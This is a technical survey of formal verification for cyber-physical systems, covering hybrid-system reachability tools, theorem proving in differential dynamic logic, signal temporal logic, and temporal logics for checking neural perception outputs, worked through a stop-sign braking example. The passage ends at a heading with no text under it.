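# Verification tools for cyber-physical systems and temporal properties of learned perception

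## Background: machines that act on what a network sees

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose behaviour depends on both software and physical motion, such as a car with automatic braking or an aircraft on autopilot. NIST's *cyber-physical systems CPS*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes engineered networks of interacting physical and computational parts, and lists health care, traffic management, manufacturing and energy supply among their uses. Errors in such software can kill people, so researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that a machine will behave as it should in every situation that a model of it allows. They have had success with machines that a few physical quantities describe well. But many current machines steer by the output of a neural network that processes camera images, and a proof about a few physical quantities does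 not automatically cover the network.

### A car, a stop sign and a few numbers

A car approaches a stop sign at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It can brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Its software makes one control decision per control interval, T = 0.5 s. A camera delivers 10 frames per second, or five per decision, and the car moves one metre between frames. Full braking from 10 m/s takes 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration).

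Whether the car stops in time depends on its position x, its speed v, and the position m of the sign. Physical quantities like these make up the state of the system. Between two decisions the state changes smoothly, according to the differential equations x′ = v and v′ = a, where a is the acceleration the software has chosen. At each decision, a jumps to a new value. A mathematical model that combines such jumps with continuous change is called a hybrid system. The property to prove is that x never exceeds m, however long the car drives and whatever permitted choices its software makes. Existing tools can prove this for a suitable braking rule.

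They cannot do so by trying every run, because there are infinitely many. Many verifiers compute with sets of states instead. Suppose the software picks some acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s² and holds it for one control interval. Half a second later the car has covered between 4.5 and 5.25 metres, and its speed is between 8 and 11 m/s. The reachable set is the set of all states the car can be in at that moment. Here it is a line, because distance and speed vary together. A car that braked hard is slower and has not travelled as far. A verifier might store only the two ranges, which form a rectangle around the line. The rectangle is an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain the true reachable set. It also contains states that cannot occur, such as a speed of 11 m/s after only 4.5 metres.

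If the rectangle contains no bad state, neither does the reachable set, and the proof holds. If it does contain one, the verifier cannot determine whether the car could reach that state, so it has to return "unknown" or try a tighter shape. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A sound verifier may still return "unknown" for a safe car, and it will do so more often the cruder its over-approximations are.

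### The camera enters the loop

In the model, the sign's position is a number, m. A real car must estimate it from images, and a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, none of which is the distance to the sign. The perception component is the part of the machine that turns sensor data into labels, positions or other estimates. It is typically a neural network trained on examples.

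State, image and action form a cycle called the closed loop. The state (where the car is) determines the image the camera takes, the perception component and the control software turn that image into an action, and the action produces the next state and so the next image. Perception errors are harder to judge in a closed loop than on a fixed collection of photographs because an error can change the images that follow. If the network misses the sign in one frame, the car may brake a little later, so the next images show the sign from closer by. Some misses do no harm, but others leave the car in a position where no later correct answer can help.

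Counting correct frames does not distinguish harmless misses from dangerous ones. If a network finds the sign in 90 of 100 frames, ten evenly spaced misses hardly affect the control software, but ten misses in a row last a second, during which the car travels 10 metres.

### Three demands on vision over time

Those two networks differ in their temporal properties, which describe a whole run rather than one moment. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, explain that temporal logics express such properties using operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". They also distinguish safety, the requirement that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens.

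- A visible sign gets reported in time. Whenever the sign stands in plain view within 40 metres, say, the perception component reports it within 0.3 seconds (three frames).
- A label does not flicker. Once the component has reported a stop sign, it keeps reporting a stop sign until the car has passed it.
- An object that passes behind another still exists. If a truck drives between the car and the sign, the sign stays in the car's picture of the world.

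The requirement for a timely report needs a deadline, because without one a component that first reported the sign as the car rolled past would satisfy the property. At 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 metres to stop and can cover another 5 metres before the next control decision, so a first report at 17 metres may be too late.

A network that gave the right answer on every frame would report visible signs promptly and never flicker, but it could still miss the hidden sign. When a truck blocks the sign, "no sign" is the right answer for that image alone. Only the earlier frames contain evidence of the sign behind the truck.

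Something close to flicker occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. Fortune (2019), reporting on the agency's findings, wrote that the classification changed several times. The system tracked her until impact, but it did not correctly predict her path or slow down in response to her. The changing label was one of several failures. The design ruled out emergency braking solely to make a crash less severe, and the human operator was looking down at her phone. A rule against flicker alone would not have been enough, since a system that classified the woman as a vehicle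 for all 5.6 seconds would have satisfied it.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car, which also hit her and dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres), according to a regulatory filing by its operator, Cruise (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the driverless car's sensors had registered the earlier collision before the woman dropped out of view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to a passage of the technical investigation quoted by The Autopian, only her raised leg remained in the lidar's view, detections became inconsistent, and the tracked position no longer matched the real one. The software was still tracking her, but it placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and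 classified the impact as a side collision. A useful property about hidden objects therefore has to constrain where the object may be, which is much harder to write down than a requirement that it still exist.

### A claim from 2019

In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a short paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2019, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) argued that existing verification tools could not prove properties of this kind, for reasons on both sides of the field. They still saw value in proof, arguing that a purely statistical case for safety needs an unrealistic amount of driving and that even a slight change to the software would force engineers to start collecting evidence again. They also cited earlier successes, such as one team's proof that an adaptive cruise control policy keeps all the cars on a road safely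 apart for any length of time.

Proofs of that sort, they argued, rest on three assumptions that break down in real autonomous systems.

1. **A symbolic state known in advance.** The designer assumes that the system has the values of the relevant quantities, at least within some error bound. In the stop-sign model this is the number m.
2. **Known decision processes.** The designer must be able to list what the controlled vehicle might do in each state, and what every other agent might do. The list may leave choices open, but it must be complete.
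3. **Accurate kinematics.** The equations of motion must predict the effect of each action well enough. On an icy road where the brakes achieve 2 m/s² and not 4, a proof about the car in the example no longer applies to it.

A camera undermines the assumption about the symbolic state. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) sets out precisely how guarantees depend on such assumptions. A proof establishes a guarantee about a model, and an assumption is a condition, possibly false, that links the model to the real machine in its real surroundings. The guarantee carries over to the machine only if the assumptions hold there. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published from 2014 to 2024. Of the tags they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, while sensing and perception together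 accounted for 8.5%. Perception assumptions were also less common for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, the reverse of what one would hope. The count probably understates assumptions about perception somewhat because, as Li and colleagues note, some papers include perception in a larger abstract model. But engineers cannot easily test an assumption that is included in a model and not stated separately.

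In a passage on future work, Fulton and colleagues describe verifiers for cyber-physical systems as excellent at temporal properties but designed for models with few dimensions, typically 10 to 15 differential equations that refer directly to positions and velocities. They cite work that handled systems with up to a billion dimensions, but it covers only certain kinds of property and only affine systems, whose equations are linear apart from a constant. Verifiers for image-processing networks scale to large inputs, but they "do not consider the temporal nature of classification tasks". Neither kind of tool could therefore establish the temporal properties that Fulton and colleagues thought most important for vision. They name object permanence (the hidden sign), physical plausibility, and invariance to certain changes in rotation and lighting. Object permanence is the clear example of a temporal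 property, whereas rotation invariance fits the label poorly because it can be stated and checked on a single image, as a paper they cite had done.

They offer no experiment or theorem to support the claim. It describes what tool builders had aimed at by 2019, and leaves open whether the two kinds of tool could be combined with moderate effort or whether there is a more fundamental obstacle. One sound proof of a temporal property for a network on realistic images would show that the claim no longer holds.

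Researchers still describe the gap in similar terms. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a "fundamental mismatch" between the internal representations that perception systems learn and the low-dimensional states that temporal logics refer to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes an explicit model of objects and their relations as the interface between the two, but acknowledges that the link from observations to the model's symbols is often incomplete in open environments. Both papers introduce their own research programmes, which is some reason to stress the gap. They are stronger evidence that the problem persists than of what particular methods can do.

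### Safety rules on detected positions

Fulton and colleagues had a partial remedy, a learning system called FOSSIL. It finds the safety-relevant objects in an image by template matching, which searches for regions that resemble a stored picture of each object. It then blocks any action that would violate a safety rule about the objects' positions. The team tried FOSSIL on the Atari game Road Runner and acknowledged that it does not establish that the matching is reliable.

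Their next paper on the subject, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020), replaced the templates with a network trained to detect objects. They train this detector first, using one picture of each object pasted at random places onto a background. A second network then learns to act by trial and error from the full image. Whenever it proposes an action, the detector extracts the positions of the relevant objects, and a monitor derived from a machine-checked proof tests whether the action is safe given those positions. If it is not, the system substitutes a random safe action.

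In four simulated environments the system took no unsafe action during training, while the same learning algorithm without the monitor took between 3,733 and 13,983 (medians over at least four runs). The monitor did not reduce reward by much, and in the cruise-control environment the monitored system ended with nearly twice the reward of the unmonitored one. The environments were simple, however, with scenes so plain that Hunt and colleagues cut their detector down to the first stage of a standard network.

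The accompanying theorem states that every state along a run is safe if four assumptions hold. One is that the detector places every relevant object within a known distance of its true position. In the stop-sign example, a bound of one metre would mean treating the sign as one metre closer than reported, so the car would allow 13.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s instead of the 12.5 it needs. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That seems fair for their test environments, but the position bound is a strong assumption on a road. If it holds in every frame, the detector can neither report a visible sign late nor lose it for a moment, so the assumption already includes two of the three temporal demands. The bound cannot hold for an object hidden behind a truck, because the detector works on one image at a time and that image does not contain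 the object.

Hunt and colleagues did not prove the bound for their detector. As the next step, they proposed applying tools from adversarial robustness to it, the same tools that the workshop paper had described as not accounting for time.

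## How hybrid-system verifiers prove properties over time

The verifiers for cyber-physical systems that Fulton and colleagues named handle time in two different ways, neither of which they criticized. SpaceEx and Flow* over-approximate the reachable set for one short stretch of time after another, as do CORA and JuliaReach, two other tools in current use. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover that derives the property from the equations by rules of logic, with a person's help when its automatic search gets stuck.

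### Modes, flows, guards and resets

Tools that compute reachable sets usually model the machine as a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, such as "cruising" and "braking". Each mode has a flow, the differential equations that govern the state while the machine is in that mode. A guard is a condition on the state under which the machine can switch to another mode, and a reset gives variables new values when it switches.

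In a simpler example than the car that decides every half second, a car cruises at constant speed (x′ = v, v′ = 0) until it reaches a marker 20 metres down the road, then brakes at 4 m/s² (x′ = v, v′ = −4) until it stops. The guard for braking is x = 20, and the switch needs no reset because position and speed carry over unchanged. To model software that decides only every half second, one would add a clock t with flow t′ = 1, guard t = 0.5 and reset t := 0.

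Larger examples come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" among hybrid-system verifiers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for linear systems, in which the rates of change are linear functions of the state and the inputs. One benchmark is a spacecraft with three modes: it approaches a target from up to 1,000 metres away, attempts a rendezvous within 100 metres, or aborts. Another is an electromechanical brake with one mode and a transition from that mode back to itself, which fires 1,001 times within a tenth of a second.

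### From one set of states to the next

Suppose the simple car starts somewhere in the first metre of road at between 9 and 10 m/s, and the sign is at 33 metres. A verifier that uses boxes and half-second steps works as follows.

1. It starts from the box of initial states, with x between 0 and 1 and v between 9 and 10.
2. It encloses the flow. After half a second the car is between 4.5 and 6 metres down the road, but a proof has to cover the moments in between as well. The verifier therefore computes a box that contains every state during the whole half second, with x from 0 to 6.
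3. It intersects each enclosure with the guard. The enclosure for the stretch from 1.5 to 2 seconds runs from 13.5 to 21 metres, so it contains the marker at 20.
4. It switches mode. The states on the guard have x = 20 and v between 9 and 10, and the verifier continues from there with the braking equations.
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a final time that the user has set.
6. It compares every enclosure with the unsafe set, here x > 33.

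The braking phase then looks like this:

| Time since braking began (s) | Positions during the step (m) | Speeds at the end of the step (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 20 to 24.5 | 7 to 8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24 to 28 | 5 to 6 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 27 to 30.5 | 3 to 4 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 29 to 32 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 30 to 32.5 | 0 |

No enclosure reaches past 32.5 metres, so the car stops in time from every one of the infinitely many starting states.

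The example is an easy case. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that tools cannot compute the exact reachable set in general, so they compute a tight enclosure of it instead. Its tightness depends on settings such as the step size, which users have mostly had to tune by hand.

Guards are also difficult to handle because different starting states reach them at different times. In the example, states reach the marker between 1.9 and 2.2 seconds, so two successive enclosures touch it. Both lead to the same simple set at x = 20, but with more variables they generally lead to different sets. The verifier must then either follow each set separately, which can multiply the number of sets at every switch, or merge them into one larger set that contains states the machine cannot reach.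 For the spacecraft benchmarks in which an abort may happen at any time within a window, CORA merges all the sets that touch the guard before it computes the intersection.

### Boxes that grow while the true set does not

Boxes lose no precision in the braking example, because the fastest car is also the farthest along at every step. They work poorly when the motion rotates the set, which happens whenever something oscillates. For example, the position and speed of a weight on a spring trace out an ellipse, or a circle in suitable units.

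Suppose a square one unit wide turns by 45° per step. After one step it stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 units wide. If the verifier continues from that box instead of the square, the box around the next result is 2 units wide. Each step multiplies the width by √2, so after ten steps the box is 32 units wide. The true square has turned through 450°, so it lies flat again and is still one unit wide. This growth of the box is called the wrapping effect, and smaller steps make it worse. If the verifier covers the same 450° in a hundred steps of 4.5°, its final box is more than 1,400 times too wide.

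Using a shape called a zonotope removes the problem. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, … called generators, and contains every point c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … in which each factor α lies between −1 and 1. The square is a zonotope with two generators. To rotate it, the verifier rotates the centre and the generators, which gives exactly the rotated square. The same method is exact for any linear map. A zonotope can also represent the diagonal line of states that the stop-sign car can reach in half a second. Its centre is at 4.875 metres and 9.5 m/s, and its single generator is (0.375, 1.5).

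If the inputs are uncertain, every step adds generators to the zonotope and makes it more complicated, so tools cap the number of generators and simplify the zonotope when it exceeds the cap. Tools differ in which shapes they use.

- SpaceEx handles linear systems with support functions, which give the distance that a convex set extends in any chosen direction. It computes this distance for a fixed list of directions and stores the resulting polyhedron.
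- Flow* handles nonlinear systems with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values and the time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.
- CORA mostly uses zonotopes. It brings in constrained zonotopes, whose factors must also satisfy linear equations, for some guard intersections, and support functions for very large linear systems.
- JuliaReach offers boxes, zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes (which can be curved) and support functions, and its developers choose among them for each problem.

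Choosing a good set representation takes some expertise. The JuliaReach team used plain boxes for the electromechanical brake and verified it, including its 1,001 switches, in a tenth of a second.

### The stop sign by proof

The table above is about one marker, one sign and one braking strength. A theorem prover can treat all of these as symbols. KeYmaera X works in differential dynamic logic, in which a formula [α]φ means that φ holds in every state that the program α can reach. In this logic Fulton and colleagues give the car with the half-second control interval as follows, where A is the maximum acceleration and b the braking strength:

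```
v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  A ≥ 0  ∧  b > 0   →
[ { { a := −b   ∪   ?(2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(AT² + 2Tv)); a := A };
    t := 0;
    { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }
  }* ]  x ≤ m
```

The first line describes the starting conditions. In the second, the software chooses (∪) between braking, which is always allowed, and accelerating, which is allowed only if the test after the question mark succeeds. The car then moves for at most T seconds without rolling backwards, and the star means that the whole cycle can repeat any number of times. The motion may stop at any moment up to T, so the formula covers every moment of the drive, including those between decisions.

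A prover cannot check infinitely many passes through the loop one by one, so it uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies the safety property, and still holds after one pass if it held before. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for KeYmaera X's predecessor, explains how to find one for the stop sign example. The car is safe as long as it can still brake to a stop before the sign, which gives the invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

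The invariant holds at the start by assumption, and it implies x ≤ m because v² is never negative. The remaining task is to check that one pass through the loop preserves it.

If the car brakes for t seconds, its speed drops to v − bt and it covers vt − bt²/2 metres. Both sides of the invariant shrink by the same amount, 2b(vt − bt²/2), so the inequality still holds.

If the car accelerates for t seconds, its speed rises to v + At and it covers vt + At²/2 metres. The invariant requires (v + At)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vt − At²/2), which rearranges to 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt). The right-hand side grows with t, so the worst case is t = T, which is the case the software checks before letting the car accelerate.

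For the car in the example (v = 10, A = 2, b = 4, T = 0.5), the right-hand side is 100 + 6 × (0.5 + 10) = 163, and dividing by 2b = 8 gives 20.375 metres. A direct calculation gives the same distance. In half a second of acceleration the car covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 m/s, and it then needs 121/8 = 15.125 metres to stop, for a total of 20.375 metres. At 20 metres from the sign, the software must therefore not accelerate the car. If it did, the car could stop 37.5 centimetres past the sign.

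Because the proof is symbolic, it covers every car of this kind. It also shows that no fixed safety margin is enough at every speed. At 10 m/s the car needs 7.875 metres beyond its braking distance, and at 30 m/s it needs 22.875. Quesel and colleagues also consider brakes of uncertain strength, where the test has to use the guaranteed minimum braking. On an icy road with only 2 m/s² of braking available, the same car at 10 m/s would need 35.5 metres of clear road in total before it could accelerate.

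The algebra worked because the equations of motion have a polynomial solution. The prover substitutes the solution to get a statement about real numbers, which a known procedure can decide, although its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. For equations without such a solution, KeYmaera X checks the direction of motion at the boundary of the safe region. The tutorial slides *KeYmaera X* (Fulton, 2017) give the example of an aircraft that circles below prohibited airspace, with x′ = y and y′ = −x, which is the kind of rotation that makes boxes grow without limit. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the aircraft stays on its circle forever.

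The slides also show a first attempt at the full proof failing. The aircraft picks a circle of radius r ≤ h, which should keep it below height h, but the model doesn't require r to be positive, and the slides give a counterexample with r = −2. Fulton comments that most early attempts fail because they omit obvious assumptions like this one.

A proof that succeeds for a bad reason is worse than a failed proof, because the problem is harder to see. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must keep the speed at or below a set limit. The modeller has written that limit into the equations of motion to trigger the controller when the car reaches it. The proof succeeds, but it also succeeds for a controller that always accelerates, because no car in this model can exceed the limit whatever its software does. The fix is to let the modelled motion continue above the limit.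 The proof then succeeds for a correct controller and fails for the one that always accelerates.

### Writing the property down

"x never exceeds m" is about the simplest temporal property there is. For richer ones, many tools use signal temporal logic (STL). Its formulas follow a short grammar:

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

Here μ is an atom, an inequality over the state such as x ≤ 33. The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ ("until") holds if φ₂ is true at some time between a and b and φ₁ is true at every moment before that. The other operators follow from these. ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually") is short for true U[a,b] φ, and □[a,b] φ ("always") is short for ¬◇[a,b] ¬φ, which means that φ is never false between a and b. Operators can also be nested. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of an oil drill whose bit must not keep sticking. They write this as ◇[0,T] □[0,∞) Steady, which means that the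 drill reaches steady rotation within time T and maintains it from then on.

A run either satisfies a formula or it does not, but it is often useful to know by how much. The satisfaction margin is a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Most papers call it "robustness", which invites confusion with the robustness of image classifiers. The rules are simple:

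- The margin of an atom f ≥ 0 is the value of f, so x ≤ 33 has the margin 33 − x.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the interval, and "eventually" the largest.
- "Until" considers each possible moment for φ₂. It takes the smaller of φ₂'s margin at that moment and φ₁'s lowest margin before it, and keeps the best result.

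Suppose the car brakes from 10 m/s with the sign 13 metres ahead. It stops after 12.5 metres, so "always x ≤ m" has a margin of 0.5. Now also require the speed to fall to 1 m/s within 2 seconds. After 2 seconds the car is still moving at 2 m/s, so the best margin for the speed requirement is 1 − 2 = −1, and the combined formula also has a margin of −1. With a deadline of 2.5 seconds, the speed requirement has a margin of 1 and the combined formula has a margin of 0.5. Combining the requirements with "and" compares metres with metres per second. Whether the result is positive or negative is meaningful, but its size depends on the units, so one has to scale the atoms before relying on it.

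### Deciding "always" and "eventually" on sets

A margin describes a single run, but a verifier works with sets that represent infinitely many runs. "Always" is easy to extend to these sets, because the property holds if every enclosure for the interval lies inside the safe region. This check established x ≤ 33 in the table.

"Eventually within" is harder to prove. The obvious method is to check whether the entire reachable set lies in the target region at some single moment. This is sound, but it can fail to prove true properties because different runs may reach the target at different times. Suppose several cars start at x = 0 and each holds a constant speed between 9 and 10 m/s. Every car passes through the zone from 36 to 38 metres within 5 seconds. But the fastest car leaves the zone at 3.8 seconds and the slowest enters it at 4, so the cars are never all inside at once and the check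 fails.

Kochdumper and Bak found this weakness in an earlier method that translates STL into conditions on whole reachable sets. Their verifier tracks which starting states and inputs lead to which later states, so it can split the starting set and check each part separately. For the cars above, three speed bands are enough (9 to 9.4, 9.4 to 9.9 and 9.9 to 10 m/s), because for each band there is a moment when all its cars are in the zone. The verifier also refines its settings automatically, and it returns a violating run if the property is false. Kochdumper and Bak guarantee an answer in finite time for every decidable problem. They demonstrate the verifier only on linear systems but expect the idea to extend to nonlinear and hybrid ones.

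A verifier can also check a deadline as a safety property. One of the competition's benchmarks asks whether two gears mesh within 0.2 seconds. The model contains a clock t and a monitor that switches permanently from "free" to "meshed" when the gears engage. The verifier only has to show that the machine never reaches a state with the monitor in "free" and t ≥ 0.2. Because the switch is permanent, this check works even if different runs mesh at different times. It assumes that time in the model cannot stop, because a run that froze at 0.1 seconds would never reach the forbidden state and would pass without meshing.

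### Guarantees with and without an end time

Most reachability results hold only up to a final time, such as 20 seconds for a platoon of vehicles in the competition or 300 minutes for the spacecraft. An STL formula whose intervals are all finite needs a guarantee only up to some final time, but an "always" operator with no end time needs one for all future time.

The stop-sign proof holds for all time because the invariant covers any number of passes through the loop. A reachability tool can sometimes prove a property for all time too, by finding an invariant numerically. In one variant of the platoon benchmark, three vehicles must always keep their minimum distance, even though communication between them may fail and return. The CORA team took the reachable set at 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1% and checked whether the later sets re-entered it. If every run that starts in the enlarged set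 returns to it, the sets already computed cover all time.

Quesel and colleagues note that a fully automatic verifier for all hybrid systems is provably impossible, and that the problem is not even semi-decidable, so no program is guaranteed to confirm every true property, even with unlimited time. Reachability tools therefore restrict the systems they handle or the time horizon. KeYmaera X restricts neither, but people must supply the invariants it cannot find.

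### What the tools managed in 2026

Two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, entered the linear category of ARCH-COMP in 2026. Some of their computation times, in seconds:

| Benchmark | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading in a block, 1,000 variables | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Heat spreading in a block, 125,000 variables | 1,193 | no result |
| Randomly generated system, 5,000 variables | 27 | no result |
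| Powertrain of a car, 51 variables | 227 | 0.009 |
| Electromechanical brake, 1,001 switches | 23 | 0.10 |
| Spacecraft, abort at any moment in 240 minutes | 239 | no result |
| Platoon, unlimited time | 162 | no result |

Althoff and colleagues decline to rank the tools, which seems right given such large differences in both directions. The powertrain has the most interesting temporal property. Its gears have some play, and when the driver goes from full deceleration to full acceleration, the gears must leave contact on one side, cross the gap, and make contact on the other side without falling back into the gap. The STL formula for this nests several "until" operators, and its atoms are the automaton's three modes.

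The random systems are probably the best indication of how tools perform in ordinary use, as Althoff and colleagues suggest, because the server generates them and developers cannot tune their tools in advance. CORA solved all six, each in under 50 seconds. But these systems have no mode switches, and their parameters make disturbances die away, which also keeps enclosure errors from building up.

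The heat benchmark is easier than its size suggests because the only uncertainty is a single number, the starting temperature of the heated region, and the property concerns the temperature at one point. Neither tool solved the version with a million variables. JuliaReach solved the 125,000-variable version when it checked only moments 0.02 seconds apart, which gives a weaker guarantee because it doesn't cover the time in between.

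Nonlinear systems have their own category. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) list six tools and seven benchmarks for it, and only two of the benchmarks have hybrid features. Neither SpaceEx nor Flow* took part in the linear or the nonlinear category. Holzinger and Ladner report in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that outside evaluators reran both linear tools and five of the six nonlinear ones and judged them repeatable.

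Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare how much help theorem provers need to complete proofs. On 61 small hybrid examples, some of them from the tutorial by Quesel and colleagues, KeYmaera X proved 50 with no help and 60 when a person supplied a proof script. The remaining example requires a proof that the system makes progress, and the tool failed to prove it in earlier years too. On 141 nonlinear examples without mode switches, the fully automatic mode improved from 59 proofs in 2025 to 85 in 2026. On eight larger case studies about trains, aircraft and robots, it proved five, while the tool proved all eight with scripts. Writing a script can take a lot of expert work, which the reported checking times of a few seconds do not include.

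### Why time is tractable in these models

Every method above relies on the state containing everything that matters for the future. The verifier uses the equations to compute the next set of states from the current one, so it doesn't need to track how the machine got there. It can cover an hour of driving by repeating this step, and with an invariant it only needs to check one step. When a property depends on the past, as with the gears, the modeller adds a variable that records the relevant fact.

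The properties also use the model's variables. Position, speed, clock and mode appear in both the equations and the atoms of the formula, so checking an atom means comparing two sets.

A camera image satisfies neither condition. No equation gives the next image from the current one, since the next image may show something that a truck was hiding a moment ago. Nor can one write "a stop sign is in view" as an atomic inequality over a few pixels. The image's size is a lesser obstacle, at least where the equations are linear. CORA solved a heat benchmark that has more variables than a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has numbers, but there a known linear equation gives each temperature from its neighbours.

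## Stating temporal properties of perception and checking them on single runs

An STL atom such as x ≤ 33 needs a quantity that has a value at every moment of the run. A perception component instead outputs a list of detected objects for each frame, and this list can be empty in one frame and contain a dozen entries in the next. An entry usually has a class ("stop sign", "cyclist"), a confidence between 0 and 1, a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) and a numeric identifier. A tracking algorithm gives the same identifier to detections in different frames when it matches them to the same object.

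Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) point out in *PerceMon* that STL can handle such data if the number of objects is fixed, because an engineer can then define a separate signal for each property of each object. But STL cannot express a condition on however many objects a frame contains or compare objects in different frames, and a rule against flickering labels must do both.

### Quantifiers over objects and a stored moment

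Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) in 2018, adding quantifiers and a freeze operator to temporal logic. The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ range over the objects in a frame, however many there are. The freeze operator stores the time at which an object is selected, so that later parts of the formula can measure how long ago that was and refer to the object's attributes at that moment. The atoms refer to an object's class C(a), confidence P(a) and identifier.

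TQTL cannot describe where objects are relative to each other. Spatio-temporal quality logic, the language of the PerceMon tool, adds operations on bounding boxes, such as intersection and area. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) with 15 worked requirements. STPL also adds operations on bounding boxes, and it works in three dimensions as well. It can express the requirement that objects do not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point.

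One of their requirements is that a newly detected object gets a class within one second and then keeps it until it disappears. For objects that already have a class, the formula is (with the variables renamed):

```
□ ∀a@x. □ ∀b. ( (b = a  ∧  F − x ≥ 1)  →  C(a) = C(b) )
```

- □ means that what follows must hold from every frame of the recording.
- ∀a@x picks each object a in that frame in turn and stores the frame number as x.
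- The inner □ moves on through that frame and all later ones.
- ∀b picks each object b in the later frame.
- b = a holds if the two have the same identifier, and F − x ≥ 1 holds from the frame after x onwards (F is the current frame number).
- C(a) = C(b) then requires that the class a had in frame x is the class b has now.

Without the stored x, C(a) would refer to the object's class in the current frame, so the formula would compare that class with itself and always be true.

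### Six frames from a recorded drive

Hekmatnejad and colleagues evaluate their formulas on six consecutive frames, 0.04 seconds apart, from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. A neural network called SqueezeDet supplied the detections, and the team assigned the identifiers by hand. The table gives the left and right edges of each bounding box in pixels.

| Identifier | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
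|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car, 58–220 | car, 61–217 | car, 58–220 | car, 56–216 | car, 53–217 | car, 52–216 |
| 2 | cyclist, 479–690 | cyclist, 493–699 | pedestrian, 511–724 | cyclist, 493–705 | pedestrian, 551–658 | cyclist, 506–695 |
| 3 | pedestrian, 522–632 | pedestrian, 877–972 | pedestrian, 911–1001 | pedestrian, 541–649 | – | pedestrian, 552–669 |
| 4 | pedestrian, 861–954 | – | – | car, 926–1004 | – | – |
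| 5 | – | – | – | pedestrian, 938–998 | – | – |

Object 1 satisfies the formula because it is a car throughout. Object 2 violates it. If the formula stores frame 0, where object 2 is a cyclist, and compares it with frame 2, where it is a pedestrian, the classes differ. One such pair of frames makes the whole formula false. Object 4 also violates it, since it is a pedestrian in frame 0 and a car in frame 3. Objects 3 and 5 satisfy it.

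Object 2's boxes overlap by more than 85% from each frame to the next in frames 1 to 3, so the detector did change its label for one thing from cyclist to pedestrian and back. In frame 4, however, identifier 2 has moved to a different detection. Its box almost coincides with the box that had identifier 3 in frame 3, and the cyclist is missing from the frame. Object 3's box jumps 355 pixels to the right after frame 0 and 370 pixels to the left after frame 2, and the object passes the test only because everything that had its identifier was a pedestrian.

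Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that some objects in this table are not tracked correctly. Their simplest formulas assume a tracker that gives every object a unique identifier. As an alternative, they propose treating two detections as the same object if their boxes intersect and their classes agree. This method cannot check the label rule, because a formula that compares only detections with equal classes can never find a change of class. Matching on the boxes alone would avoid this problem, but it would mix up neighbouring objects at a crowded crossing.

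### A deadline from the braking distance

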